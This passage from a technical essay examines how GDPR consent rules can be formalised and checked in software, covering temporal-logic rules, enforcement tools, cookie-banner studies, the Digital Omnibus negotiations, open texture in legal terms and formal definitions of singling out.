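Mixed purposes are harder still. Tschantz and colleagues imagine a man in Philadelphia with a business meeting in New York and a lecture to give in Washington. He would drive to either one alone, but he has time for both only if he flies. He takes each flight only because he has both purposes, so each flight seems to be for both, which would mean the lecture's organisers have to pay for his trip to New York. Tschantz and colleagues have no solution. The same problem arises when a shop keeps purchase histories for both recommendations and advertising.

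Their practical advice is to turn purposes into simpler rules. A hospital could ban doctors from referring patients to their own practices, or require a second opinion first. In *Enforcing Purpose of Use via Workflows*, Jafari, Safavi-Naini and Sheppard propose something similar for software by tying a purpose to a set sequence of steps. The shop could specify that only the mailing program may read the newsletter list, and only to send one issue a week. These rules will sometimes block a legitimate use, but a program can check them without information about anyone's intent.

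### "To improve our services" and "to train AI models"

Almost any use of data might improve some service, so if the declared purpose is "to improve our services", B(p) contains nearly every behaviour and no log could show a violation. Before anyone collects data, a human inspector could test the purpose by trying to name a use of the same data that it rules out and that some people would want to refuse. If nobody can find one, the purpose is too vague.

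European regulators have long objected to such wording. In a 2013 opinion on purpose limitation, they said that "improving users' experience", "marketing purposes" and "future research" would usually be too vague without more detail. In later guidelines on transparency, they rejected "to develop new services" because the reader cannot tell what the services are or how the data will help. Companies still use these phrases. Santos, Rossi and colleagues found that 61% of the cookie banners that gave any purpose mentioned improving the user experience, or about half of all 407 banners. They recommend that regulators standardise the names of common purposes. That would also limit the regrouping trick, since a shop could no longer invent a category broad enough for all ten of its uses.

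"To train AI models" fails the test because it would cover a spam filter, a model that guesses which customers are pregnant and a model that sets insurance prices. Plenty of people would accept the first and refuse the other two. The phrase does exclude some uses, since a company could not use it to justify sending emails.

In its 2024 guidance on AI development, the French data protection authority similarly considers "developing a generative AI model" too vague a purpose unless the developer also states what the model will be able to do, such as answering questions, translating and summarising text. The UK's regulator treats developing a generative model and building an application on it as separate purposes. Both positions apply even where the developer relies on a legal basis other than consent.

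A list of capabilities is still not a list of uses. A model that can summarise text can summarise news articles or medical records, and the developer of a general-purpose model may not know which its customers will choose. Consent to the training could not then cover those later uses of personal data, which would need their own purpose and legal basis. A company training a model for one job has less excuse for not naming the use. Meta's engineers already have to link each training job to a stated business purpose, and a purpose such as "to filter spam from your messages" is short enough to put beside a consent box.

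## Consent before use, by a clear act, and open to withdrawal

The remaining conditions for valid consent concern events and their order. The person has to do something to consent, the controller may use the data only after that, and the controller has to stop using it when the person withdraws consent. Programs routinely record events and their times, so these conditions are easier to turn into formal rules than "freely given" or "informed".

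### The rule as a formula

In words, the rule is that whenever a controller uses a person's data for some purpose, that person consented to the purpose earlier and has not withdrawn since. Temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "since" to ordinary logic, puts this in one line:

ALWAYS (use(u, p) ⇒ (¬withdraw(u, p) SINCE consent(u, p)))

Here u is the person, p is the purpose, and ⇒ means "implies". "A SINCE B" is true at a given moment if B happened at some point and A has been true at every moment after it, up to now. The rule covers only uses that rely on consent, so it doesn't apply to printing a customer's address on a parcel.

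Suppose the shop's log for one customer, Ana, has five entries about the newsletter:

| Step | Time | Event | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday 09:00 | consent: Ana ticks the box | Nothing to check |
| 2 | Tuesday 08:00 | use: the mailing program sends her an issue | Holds |
| 3 | Wednesday 14:00 | withdraw: Ana clicks the unsubscribe link | Nothing to check |
| 4 | Thursday 02:00 | use: a backup job copies the list, with her address still on it | Broken |
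| 5 | Friday 10:00 | consent: Ana ticks the box again | Nothing to check |

Step 4 breaks the rule although Ana received nothing. The unsubscribe link hid her address from the mailing program without deleting it, and the backup job copied the whole list. Storing data counts as processing, so the copy is a use. Her new consent on Friday does not apply retroactively to the copy, and Tuesday's issue remains lawful after her withdrawal on Wednesday. The formula gets both cases right because its result for each use depends only on the circumstances at the time of that use.

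The shop might reply that backups serve security, which is a different purpose with a different legal basis. The log entry would then be use(Ana, security), and the rule would not apply to it. But the shop would have needed to choose that basis, and tell its customers, before it collected the addresses. So the verdict on step 4 depends on the label somebody at the shop gave the backup job, possibly without thinking about consent.

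A program that checks the rule does not have to reread the log each time. It can keep one yes-or-no value, a, for each person and purpose, and update it at every step i:

aᵢ = consentᵢ ∨ (¬withdrawᵢ ∧ aᵢ₋₁)

A use at step i passes if aᵢ is true. This works well if every event has its own step. If the log groups events by the second, and Ana consents and withdraws within the same second, the formula counts her as consenting even if she withdrew last. A cookie that a site stores just before the consent click also passes if both fall in the same second.

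This check can reveal a violation but cannot rule one out, because a clean log shows only that the recorded uses followed recorded consents. An employee may have copied the list without leaving an entry, and the "consent" recorded on Monday may have been a box that the shop ticked itself.

### Monitoring and enforcement

*Monitoring the GDPR* (Arfelt, Basin and Debois, 2019) formalises people's rights under the regulation in temporal logic and checks industrial logs against them. Such a monitor would report Ana's backup job after it had run. *Enforcing the GDPR* (Hublet, Basin and Krstić, 2023) shows how software can prevent such violations in web applications. Computer scientists call this prevention "enforcement", although lawyers use the word for what authorities do after a violation.

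In *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification*, Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić (2024) say that a system under an enforcer's supervision must report its relevant actions and let the enforcer block some of them, such as using an address, and trigger others, such as deleting it. The shop's backup job would have to request permission at 02:00 on Thursday, and the enforcer would refuse. An enforcer that refused everything would also satisfy the rule, so Hublet and colleagues distinguish "transparent" enforcement, which intervenes only where the system would otherwise break the rule.

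Their introductory example is a policy that lets a system use data only if the user consented beforehand. It has no withdrawal clause, so it would allow step 4, because Ana consented on Monday. The SINCE version covers withdrawal, and an enforcer can apply either policy by blocking uses.

Deletion is harder to specify. If the rule is "If Ana withdraws, the shop eventually deletes her address", no log can show that the shop broke it, since the shop might still delete the address tomorrow. The rule needs a deadline. Article 17 of the GDPR requires erasure "without undue delay", so an engineer has to pick a specific limit, say 30 days. The enforcer can then trigger the deletion itself if the shop has not deleted the address by the last day.

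For the GDPR as a whole, Hublet and colleagues started from DAPRECO, a collection of 966 logical formulas that covers most of the regulation. They translated it into temporal logic and then reworked the provisions it covers in Articles 5, 6, 7, 11, 12, 13 and 17. These include the principles of data protection, the legal bases, consent, information duties and erasure.

Their worked example is Article 7(1), the controller's duty to be able to prove consent. Legal experts had already reviewed the DAPRECO formula for this duty, but it got the timing wrong, imposing the duty only if the person gave consent at the same moment as the company used the data. Ana consented on Monday and the shop used her address on Tuesday, so under this formula the shop would not have had to prove her consent. Hublet and colleagues corrected this by adding the operator ONCE, which means "now or at some time in the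 past". They suspect that the reviewers missed the mistake because the older notation for time was too complicated and nobody had documented what its terms meant.

The corrected formula needs other rules beside it because it applies only where processing rests on a consent that the person has previously given. If a company claims a consent that nobody gave, that condition is false, so the formula is satisfied and the processing goes ahead. A separate rule, such as the SINCE rule above, has to cover this case. The enforcer also relies on the system to report whether the controller can demonstrate consent, so a system that always reports "yes" would defeat this check.

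Hublet and colleagues set four requirements for such a specification. Software can settle only one of them, whether an enforcer for the specification can exist. A technical expert has to judge whether the system reports every relevant action and carries out the enforcer's commands. A legal expert has to judge whether the formulas are an acceptable reading of the law. Both experts have to be able to understand the formulas. No legal expert took part in this first case study, so the corrected formulas still need the legal review that the method requires.

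### Comparing policies before the data move

The temporal rule treats consent as a yes or no for each purpose. PILOT, the policy language of Pardo and Le Métayer, can express more detailed choices, and it applies them earlier, when a company asks for the data.

Besides purposes, recipients and deadlines for erasing the data, a PILOT policy names a type of data and can set conditions on collecting it or passing it on. The person's device compares the company's policy with the person's before it sends anything. Pardo and Le Métayer count the company's policy as at least as restrictive if all of the following hold:

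- Its type of data is the same as the person's or part of it, as a city is part of an address.
- Its recipient is the one the person named, or belongs to it, as Google belongs to Alphabet.
- Each of its purposes falls under a purpose that the person allows.
- Its deadline is no later than the person's.
- Each transfer it plans matches a transfer that the person allows, with the same tests for recipient, purposes and deadline.

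In the flight search example, Alice lets flights.com use a cookie for special offers until 21 December 2024, and allows no transfers. The test would treat some possible requests from the site as follows:

| What flights.com asks for | Result |
|---|---|
| Special offers until 21 December 2024 | Pass |
| Special offers until 1 November 2024 | Pass, because it erases the data sooner |
| Special offers until 31 January 2025 | Fail, because it keeps the data too long |
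| Special offers until 21 December, and a transfer to hotels.com for hotel adverts | Fail, because Alice allows no transfers |

Alice also sets the condition that the site must send the cookie over an encrypted connection. The test does not compare conditions. This does no harm at collection, because Alice's own device checks her condition before it sends anything, but it matters for transfers. Suppose she allowed the transfer to hotels.com only over an encrypted connection, and flights.com planned the same transfer with no such condition. The policies would still pass the test. Flights.com would then store the data with its own policy attached, and later transfers would follow that policy, so Alice's condition would be lost.

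Pardo and Le Métayer wrote the design in TLA+, a language for describing how systems behave, and used a model checker to explore every state the design could reach. The check confirmed that any policy attached to data a company holds is at least as restrictive as the person's own, and that a company never receives data before the person has received the company's policy. They call the second property a necessary condition for informed consent. It guarantees only that the policy reached Alice's device, and she may not have read it.

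They also checked that two more concrete programs follow the design, one for websites and one for shopping centres that track visitors by the Bluetooth addresses their phones broadcast. In a shopping centre, nobody can ask for consent before the phone transmits, so companies publish their policies in an online repository. The phone downloads the policies in advance and broadcasts its address along with any policy its owner accepts. A tracker has to discard any address that comes without a matching policy, but its antenna has already received the address, so the person still depends on the company to run the program as written.

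The checked model had one person, one item of data, two companies and three policies. Checking it took under ten seconds, but larger versions have too many states to explore. Pardo and Le Métayer conjecture that more people and data would not change the result, since the design handles consent for each item separately. This is plausible but unproven. They also assumed that policies are always active, so the check did not cover what happens when a deadline passes or a condition fails.

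The model's most important omission for this section is withdrawal. Its only events are a company requesting data, a person sending them, and a company transferring them, and Alice sets her policy once at the start. If she could later change it to "nothing beyond what is necessary", the first property would immediately fail, because flights.com would be holding a cookie under a policy looser than her new one. A model with withdrawal would also need a deletion event and a deadline for it. The temporal rule therefore complements PILOT, which controls what a company may receive, by covering what the company does afterwards.

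### The clear act

Both approaches start from a recorded choice, and the law is strict about what counts as one. The leading case is *Planet49* (C-673/17), which the CJEU decided on 1 October 2019. In 2013 the company Planet49 ran an online lottery in Germany. People entered their names and addresses on a page with two checkboxes. The first started empty, and people had to tick it to take part, which let sponsors contact them. The second started ticked and allowed cookies that tracked their browsing for advertising.

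The Court held that the second box did not produce valid consent, largely for reasons of evidence. If someone leaves a ticked box alone, it is practically impossible to establish objectively whether they agreed, because they may not have read the text or even noticed the box. The page can log an event when Ana ticks an empty box, but if she overlooks a ticked one, the program has to record consent without any action of hers to base it on.

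Planet49 argued that people had pressed the button to enter the lottery, but that clear act was for a different purpose and did not show consent to the cookies. The Court added that the cookie rule applies whether or not the stored information is personal data, so a site cannot avoid the rule by arguing that its identifiers are anonymous. The Court did not decide whether the first box, which people had to tick to take part, gave them a free choice, because the German court had not asked.

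Under the EDPB's guidelines, scrolling and swiping never count as consent, for similar reasons. A site can't reliably tell someone who scrolls to agree from someone who scrolls to read. The Board also points out that withdrawing consent would have to be as easy as scrolling, which would be hard to provide.

### What sites do with the choice

Sites often fail the simple version of the rule. In *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?* (2020), Matte, Bielova and Santos crawled 28,257 European websites and found 1,426 whose banners store choices in the advertising industry's standard format. On 141 of these, about one in ten, the banner recorded consent before the visitor did anything. On 27 sites it recorded consent after the visitor explicitly refused. The team tested 560 sites more thoroughly and found at least one suspected violation on 54% of them, most often preselected options.

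A later study found much worse results for refusals. *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance* (Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues, 2024) used a program to operate cookie banners of any format on 97,000 websites popular in the EU. Of the sites that offered a way to refuse, 65.4% probably kept collecting data after a refusal.

The two figures differ so much partly because they measure different things. Matte and colleagues read the banner's own record of the choice, while Bouhoula and colleagues looked at which cookies the site used afterwards. A banner can store a refusal correctly while an advertising script on the same page ignores it, and only the second method would detect this. But that method is less certain, because it relies on a trained classifier to infer what each cookie is for, and one error can make a compliant site look like a violator. Even if the classifier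 were wrong about a third of the sites it flagged, more than 40% would still be ignoring refusals.

This is a reason for engineers to put the check where the data are used. A shop that tests only whether its banner saves "no" has checked the consent record, but not whether data are used before consent, which the temporal rule forbids.

### Withdrawal once others have copies

If the shop keeps Ana's address in one database, it can check whether it has complied with a withdrawal. Once it has passed the address on, it can check compliance only in part, and the list of 22 cookie-banner requirements marks this check as impossible for an outsider.

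One example is *Proximus* (C-129/21), which the CJEU decided in October 2022. A customer of the Belgian phone company Telenet asked another company, Proximus, to remove him from its telephone directories, and Proximus did so. Telenet later sent a routine update of its customers' details, which did not mark his as confidential. Proximus's system processed the update automatically and put him back in the directories.

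The Court held that Proximus had to correct its own list and pass the withdrawal on, both to the company that had supplied the data and to the companies Proximus had supplied. Where several companies rely on the same consent, the person needs to contact only one of them to withdraw it.

The temporal rule now covers events in several companies' logs. Proximus can prove from its own log that it notified another publisher at 14:05. Any record of whether that publisher stopped using the number would be in the publisher's log, which uses its own customer numbers and clock. In the formula S, K ⊢ R, sending the notice is part of Proximus's specification, S, while the other companies' compliance has to be part of the domain knowledge, K. Someone also has to establish which of those companies rely on the same consent, since a company with its own legal basis may lawfully keep the data.

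Small failure rates also compound. Suppose an advertising network shares data with 100 companies, and each acts correctly on 99% of the withdrawals it hears about. If their failures are independent, a withdrawal that reaches all of them takes full effect only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

An acknowledgement from each recipient would help, although it proves only that the recipient got the message, not that it deleted the data. It is better not to hand out lasting copies. A company can let its partners query a database and cut off access when someone withdraws consent, or attach a short deadline to each copy, as PILOT does. With a seven-day deadline, a lost notice causes at most a week of unlawful use, provided that recipients respect the deadline. None of these measures removes what a partner has already learned from the data, including any model it has trained on them.

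### Signals and records

Much of the difficulty with banners comes from every site asking in its own way. With a machine-readable signal, the person sets a preference once, and the browser sends it to each site in a standard form. PILOT's website program works roughly this way, since Alice writes her policy before she visits flights.com.

Browsers have been able to send such signals for more than 15 years. The first widely known one, Do Not Track, let people object to tracking with one click, but the advertising industry ignored it, according to Dachwitz (2026), in *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten*. Its successor, Global Privacy Control, is a single value the browser sends with each page request. Several US jurisdictions have made it binding, according to Rijo (2026), in *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix*. It fits European law less well, because the cookie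 rule requires consent for storing information on a device whether or not anyone sells the data. Advanced Data Protection Control, which the Vienna University of Economics developed with civil society groups including noyb, lets people agree to particular purposes and controllers.

A user can refuse all data use with one browser switch, because a refusal doesn't have to be specific or informed. Legally valid consent has to be given to a named controller for a declared purpose, so a user can't accept everything with the same switch.

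German law provides for consent management services that store people's choices for individual websites, but Dachwitz reports that a late government regulation left sites free to ignore them. By June 2026, the federal data protection commissioner had certified one such service.

India's government has written a more demanding specification. Under the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, people can give, review and withdraw consent to many companies through a registered intermediary called a consent manager. Rules published in November 2025 require the consent manager to record each consent given, refused or withdrawn, the notice that accompanied each request, and any sharing of the data with another company. It must keep these records for at least seven years and give the person a machine-readable copy on request. It must also be unable to read the data that pass through its platform.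 A June 2025 requirements document from India's electronics ministry adds a validation step, in which a company checks that valid consent exists before processing any data.

Software can check most of these duties, but the records contain only two of the three kinds of event in the temporal rule. An Indian consent manager will record when Ana consented and when she withdrew, but not when a company used her data, because that happens on the company's servers. Its records can show whether she had withdrawn by Thursday, but not whether a backup job ran that night. ISO/IEC TS 27560, the international standard for consent records, has the same limit because it standardises what to record about the consent and leaves the uses to the controller.

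### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data law that includes a rule on AI training. A new Article 88b of the GDPR would have required websites to respect consents and refusals sent automatically, for instance by a browser or operating system. People would have made the choice site by site, and journalistic media would have been exempt. Large browser makers would have had four years to offer a way to send these signals, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). Article 88a, also new, would have moved the cookie rules from the ePrivacy Directive into the GDPR, required sites to let people refuse with a single click, and barred sites from asking again for six months after a refusal.

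The member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, did not want the signals. Germany and France, among others, warned of harm to European business, as Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Max Schrems of noyb replied that the tracking industry is afraid of giving consumers an easy way to say no. Both sides seem to expect that far fewer people would consent if they could refuse once and for all, which suggests that some of the consents sites collect now don't reflect what people want. A Council draft dropped Article 88b in June 2026, and in September 19 consumer groups, businesses and academics asked for it to be restored.

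Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that the negotiating mandate of 21 October 2026 strikes out both articles. The cookie rule would stay in the ePrivacy Directive. Sites would still have to offer refusal with one click, but they could ask again after four months. Someone who always refuses could be asked three times a year on each site, compared with twice under the Commission's proposal. Rudl writes that the four months would also apply after a person consents, while Rijo and KIberblick mention only refusals.

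The waiting period is another rule about events in time, and it is easy to write down:

ALWAYS (ask(u, p) ⇒ ¬ONCE[4 months] refuse(u, p))

The bracket limits ONCE to the last four months. A tester could refuse, keep the same browser, and return at intervals to see whether the banner reappears. But the site has to recognise u to follow the rule. It will probably store the refusal in the browser, so anyone who clears their cookies or switches to their phone will see the banner again. The ban also covers only the same purpose, p. A site that asked about "marketing" in January could ask about "personalised offers" in February, unless somebody decides that these are the same purpose.

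The mandate also lists six purposes that need no consent:

- transmitting a message
- providing a service that the user explicitly requested
- counting a site's own audience with anonymous, aggregated data
- measuring the audience of media services with pseudonymised data
- keeping the service or the device secure
- measuring adverts that depend only on the page being viewed

This would remove some banners but make the remaining rule harder to check from outside. The audience-counting exemption, for example, applies only if the provider doesn't share the data, combine them with data from elsewhere or use them for anything else. Today, a tester who finds an audience-counting cookie before any click has good evidence of a violation in many countries. Under the mandate, the tester would also need to know what happens to the data on the provider's servers. A binding signal would have made checking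 easier, because a tester could send the same refusal to thousands of sites and compare what each one stored.

None of this is law yet. The Council and the European Parliament can start negotiating only once Parliament has its own position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Members of Parliament presented a first draft report on 13 July 2026, and noyb's *Ranking* counts more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR and ePrivacy parts. In early October the camps were still far from agreement (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*). Rudl expects Parliament's position in February 2027. Parliament could still bring the browser signal back. If the Council's version prevails, member states will have 24 months to write it into national law, so developers may be working with today's cookie rules until 2029.

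## Open texture: why some legal terms have no fixed test

Many of the checks described so far end with someone deciding what a word covers, such as whether "marketing" and "personalised offers" are one purpose, or whether a design is "fair". People would still have to make these decisions even with better logs. Philosophers and lawyers call this difficulty open texture.

### Waismann's gold and Hart's park

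The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea of open texture in 1945. He called it "Porosität der Begriffe" (the porosity of concepts), and William Kneale suggested the English name, according to *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023). *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) says a word has open texture if there could be something for which neither the word's established use nor any fact about the world determines whether the word applies.

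One of Waismann's examples was gold, which chemists could define by its spectrum. Suppose someone finds a substance that passes every chemical test for gold but emits a new kind of radiation. The definition doesn't settle whether this is gold, because nobody had such a substance in mind when writing it. Chemists could add a clause about radiation, but another unforeseen case would always be possible.

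The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart brought the idea into law with the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car, and someone has to decide by considering the rule's purpose. *Early Lessons Learned in the ENDORSE Project* (Olislaegers, 2012) gives the real example of theft, which covered only "goods". People had assumed that goods were tangible, so when some began taking electricity, courts had to decide whether it counted.

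Shapiro and Roberts observe that open texture often appears when an assumption behind a word fails. Consent law mostly assumes that data are about one person, who can speak for them. A woman who uploads her genome to a family-history website also reveals part of her sister's. The phrase "the data subject's wishes" does not determine whether the sister must also agree.

Three other difficulties look similar but have different remedies:

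| Difficulty | Example in the park | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | How big must a toy car be to count as a vehicle? | A limit, such as one metre |
| Ambiguity | "No vehicles or trailers with engines": must both have engines? | Rewording |
| An exception that defeats the rule | An ambulance is clearly a vehicle, but someone is having a heart attack | A list of exceptions |
| Open texture | A delivery drone hovers a metre above the grass | A decision, once the case has come up |

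A programmer can handle the ambulance with a rule such as:

banned(x) ⇐ vehicle(x) ∧ ¬excepted(x)

The ambulance is a vehicle but falls under an exception, so the ban does not apply. The drone is harder because nobody has decided whether vehicle(x) is true of it. Data protection law has many rules like the one for the ambulance. *Not Hardcoding but Softcoding Data Protection* (Tamò-Larrieux, Mayer and Zihlmann) describes the law's logic as "yes, but": a company may use personal data, but only under certain conditions.

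Lawyers often use "open texture" more broadly than Waismann did, to include words such as "fair" that require someone to weigh one value against another. The broader sense is more useful for consent.

### Gaps in evidence and gaps in meaning

A consent check can fail for four reasons, and only two of them concern the meaning of a legal term.

| Why the check fails | Example | What is missing | What would settle it |
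|---|---|---|---|
| The fact lies outside the system | Did an employee copy the mailing list? | Evidence | Access, logs or an inspection |
| The fact lies in a person's mind | Was the employee afraid to refuse? | Evidence | Interviews or a user study |
| The term calls for weighing values | Is the fee "appropriate"? | Meaning | A judgment by someone with authority |
| New rulings change the meaning | Does scrolling count as consent? | Meaning | The latest ruling, until the next one |

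We can tell the two kinds apart by asking what a witness could answer if she knew every fact, including what people were thinking. She could say whether someone copied the list and whether the employee was afraid. But she might not be able to say whether €10 a month is an appropriate fee, since people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about that.

*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticises Waismann for not satisfactorily distinguishing points about meaning from points about knowledge. In another of his examples, he asks whether he can ever be certain that there is a cat next door. He might not have looked closely enough, which is a gap in evidence. Or the creature might later grow to a gigantic size, and he would have to decide whether the word "cat" still applied.

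Engineers need the distinction to know where more work will help. A shared technical format would help outsiders check whether a website had passed on a user's withdrawal of consent. But an inspector can already see the whole banner, so more data will not help her decide whether it is fair.

Many terms have gaps in both evidence and meaning. A team that separates the two can collect the evidence itself, such as whether an employee who refused lost a pay rise, and ask a lawyer only about meaning, such as whether having to fill in a longer form is an "adverse consequence".

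Changes in meaning are easy to miss because nothing in the software changes. Guitton, Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues (2024), in *The challenge of open-texture in law*, cite a 2018 ruling in which the CJEU extended the term "joint controller" to organisations that set the parameters of data processing without processing any data themselves. A program that had correctly listed a web page's controllers in 2017 could be wrong the day after the ruling, even if the page hadn't changed. Even a term that seems clear can need interpretation when someone challenges it. Switzerland's highest court had to decide whether a driver who unbuckles his seat belt at a red light does so "while driving", and held that he does.

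### A box with no test beneath it

*Engineering Compliant Software* (Oberle, Drefs and colleagues, 2012) presents a tool to help programmers comply with Germany's data protection act of the time. A lawyer first turns the act into a "norm graph" of boxes for legal concepts, connected by arrows. "Lawfulness" is at the top. Consent and permission by law are below it, and the conditions that make consent effective, including "free decision", are below consent. The tool compares the boxes at the bottom with the program's code, then works out the boxes above them.

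The example is an app that shows people where their friends are. It sends Facebook IDs and locations to Google Maps. When the code does not contain an answer, the tool prompts the programmer for one. Some questions are about missing facts, such as whether a variable called FBID refers to a person. Others depend on perception, such as whether an ID reveals someone's identity. The tool treats terms that need legal interpretation separately.

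"Free decision" is one such term. The act requires a free decision but does not define it, so its box has no test beneath it. The tool lists legal materials for and against treating a click on "accept and download" as a free decision. Some provisions suggest that tying consent to a contract can restrict people's freedom. However, legislative documents reject a strict ban on tying, and one court found that equivalent alternatives were available even though the company had an extremely high market share.

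The programmer then moves a slider between −1 and +1. The tool records a yes above 0.5 and a no below −0.5. Anything in between is borderline, and the programmer has to stop or ask a lawyer. In the example, the slider ends on the "free" side, but the app still fails because it does not tell users that their data go to Google.

The slider records the programmer's judgment but provides no test for it. Two programmers with the same materials could choose 0.4 and 0.6, and the cut-off of 0.5 is adjustable. The record is useful because a lawyer can later see which materials the programmer relied on. But a slider position saved in 2012 could easily be wrong for the same click today, because the GDPR has since replaced the rules behind it and the EDPB is much stricter about tying consent to a contract.

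### How often people disagree

Guitton and colleagues tried to measure how much of the law is open-textured. They put 20 law students in pairs and gave each pair about 5,000 words from the GDPR and three other European texts. Each student listed the open-textured words, using a broad definition that included vague and ambiguous ones. Partners agreed little when they worked alone (average kappa 24%). Kappa rose to 70% after each student saw the words that only their partner had listed and chose which to add.

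The higher figure is a weaker measure of independent judgment, since a student may add a partner's word out of deference. The team found that students gave a similar mix of reasons in both rounds, which makes careless copying less likely but does not rule out deference. The investigators who judged the EDPB's examples of consent also agreed far more after discussing them.

At least one open-textured word appeared in 61% or 65% of the GDPR's clauses, depending on the final list used. The share was 48% when only words that both partners had found independently counted, and about 75% when one student's opinion was enough. All these figures count minor and serious cases equally. The longer list, for example, includes both "month" and "human dignity". It also includes "freely given", "informed" and "unambiguous". The students had some help with "freely given", because their instructions used "freely"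 as a sample entry with the highest score for open texture.

People can also disagree about how to encode a rule that looks exact. *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), by Lisa Shay and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 52 programmers received the speed limits and a car's recorded speeds for an hour-long commute. Each wrote a program to issue speeding tickets. The results ranged from no tickets to a ticket for every reading above the limit. The programmers still had to decide whether ten minutes of speeding is one offence or hundreds, and how much to allow for measurement error. A group that worked from a legally reviewed specification diverged less, but its members still did not all agree.

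### The argument against hardcoding

Bert-Jaap Koops and Ronald Leenes put the sceptical conclusion in the title of a 2014 article, *Privacy regulation cannot be hardcoded*. They recommended cultivating the right mindset in the people who build and run systems. Olislaegers, writing two years earlier, gives the reasoning in a form that is easy to take apart:

1. Legislators deliberately word many data protection rules openly, so that the rules cover situations nobody has foreseen.
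2. An open rule gets a definite meaning only when someone interprets it in a particular situation.
3. Unless a country's highest court has ruled, no single interpretation prevails over the others.
4. Hardcoding a rule means choosing one interpretation in advance.
5. A program with a hardcoded open rule therefore enforces an interpretation that has no special authority.

The argument is sound for terms such as "appropriate", but it covers less than the title suggests because it does not apply to the ban on pre-ticked boxes, where the CJEU has ruled. The third step is also too strong, because one interpretation can carry more weight than another without being final. For example, a shop that follows the EDPB's guidelines has a better defence than one that invented its own interpretation.

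Engineers have mostly worked on the fourth step. Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues propose "softcoding", which keeps the legal parameters outside the program in documents that people can read and change. Their example is a toy robot that needs a parent's consent for children below an age limit. When the robot moves from France to Belgium, it looks up the new limit, which is 13 instead of 15. If the law changes, someone edits the document and the robot's program stays the same. Softcoding deals well with interpretations that go out of date, but it does not help anyone work out what to enter for "appropriate fee".

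Olislaegers also objects on moral grounds that hardcoding prevents companies from exercising judgment as legislators meant them to, and that it hides a choice for which the company remains legally responsible. The point about responsibility is good, since a shop can't excuse unlawful emails by blaming its software. The point about judgment is weaker for consent, because consent rules exist to protect the customer.

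Olislaegers argues that compliance software doesn't have to be fully automatic and can instead guide a person through the interpretation.

### Law that people can contest

Hildebrandt, in *The texture of text-driven normativity*, raises an objection that would apply even to a perfect encoding. Her text belongs to COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, as does Diver, in *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*. Their argument can be put like this:

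1. Legal rules cannot apply themselves, so someone has to interpret them.
2. Because someone interprets them, the people affected can argue for a different interpretation.
3. Legal protection depends on being able to argue, and also on a court being able to end the argument with a decision.
4. Self-executing code acts without anyone interpreting the rule at that moment.
5. Replacing legal rules with such code therefore removes some of the protection, even if the code usually gets the right result.

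This is why COHUBICOL considers "legal by design" an oxymoron. Hildebrandt sees the ambiguity of ordinary language as a safeguard and thinks the tension between contesting the law and settling it "must be sustained rather than resolved".

Suppose a photo service's software classifies a customer's consent as invalid and immediately deletes five years of her pictures. Even if she successfully argues that her consent was valid, she will not get the pictures back. If the software only reports a problem, she and the company can discuss it before anything is deleted. The fourth step is therefore a much stronger objection to automatic enforcement than to automatic checking. Diver similarly places tools on a spectrum, from adding labels to legal texts to publishing laws as code that machines enforce, and expects tools closer to the enforcement end to have more effect on law.

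The third step has a practical weakness because, as Guitton and colleagues point out, challenging a legal term takes time and money. Meta can spend years litigating over the word "appropriate", but a user with a €10 bill probably won't. A fixed rule might protect her better than an open one she cannot afford to contest. Diver accepts that legal texts are often obscure and expensive to use, but he warns that replacing them with code could create worse problems. Hildebrandt's argument is strongest as a case for letting people appeal against automated decisions before those decisions do irreversible harm.

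### Singling out

One-sided checks are compatible with both arguments because they don't try to define a legal term completely. Anonymous data is an example. The GDPR doesn't cover it, so a company that has truly anonymised its records needs no consent to use them. Recital 26 mentions "singling out" as a way of identifying someone but doesn't define it. Cohen and Nissim define part of it mathematically in *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out* (2019).

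They start with a description that fits exactly one record in a data set. This can happen by luck. If a data set has n records drawn at random from a population, and a description fits a share w of that population, the chance that exactly one record fits is:

n · w · (1 − w)ⁿ⁻¹

Among 365 people, the chance that exactly one was born on 30 April is about 37%, so someone who has seen none of the data could single a person out by luck. The definition therefore covers only descriptions so specific that luck would almost never work. A technique fails if its output lets an attacker single someone out with such a description much more often than luck would.

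K-anonymity is one technique that fails. It blurs records until each one looks the same as at least k − 1 others. Suppose a hospital publishes 10,000 blurred records, and five identical ones share a combination of traits found in one person in a million, which can happen when records have many fields. An attacker describes someone by these traits plus a detail that the blurring hid, such as "has a phone number ending in 0 or 1". About a fifth of people fit that detail, so the chance that exactly one of the five does is 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or 41%. Without the published records, the same description would single someone out about 0.2% of the time.

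Cohen and Nissim prove that differential privacy, which adds carefully measured random noise to results, does prevent this kind of attack. The Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, had concluded the opposite, that k-anonymity eliminated the risk of singling out and differential privacy might not.

The proof does not settle the legal question on its own. Cohen and Nissim claim to capture only "some aspect" of the legal concept, and a technique that passes their test may still allow singling out in other ways. k-anonymity fails the test, but this counts against it legally only if the law requires protection from this attack. A court might decide that it doesn't, since the attacker in the example never learns the patient's name. But anyone defending k-anonymity now has to argue for that reading of the law.

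### Safe harbours and thresholds

A safe harbour approaches the term from the other side. An authority declares that anyone who follows a certain procedure complies with the law. Let V be the set of valid consents, N the set that passes every one-sided check, and H the set covered by a safe harbour. Then:

H ⊆ V ⊆ N

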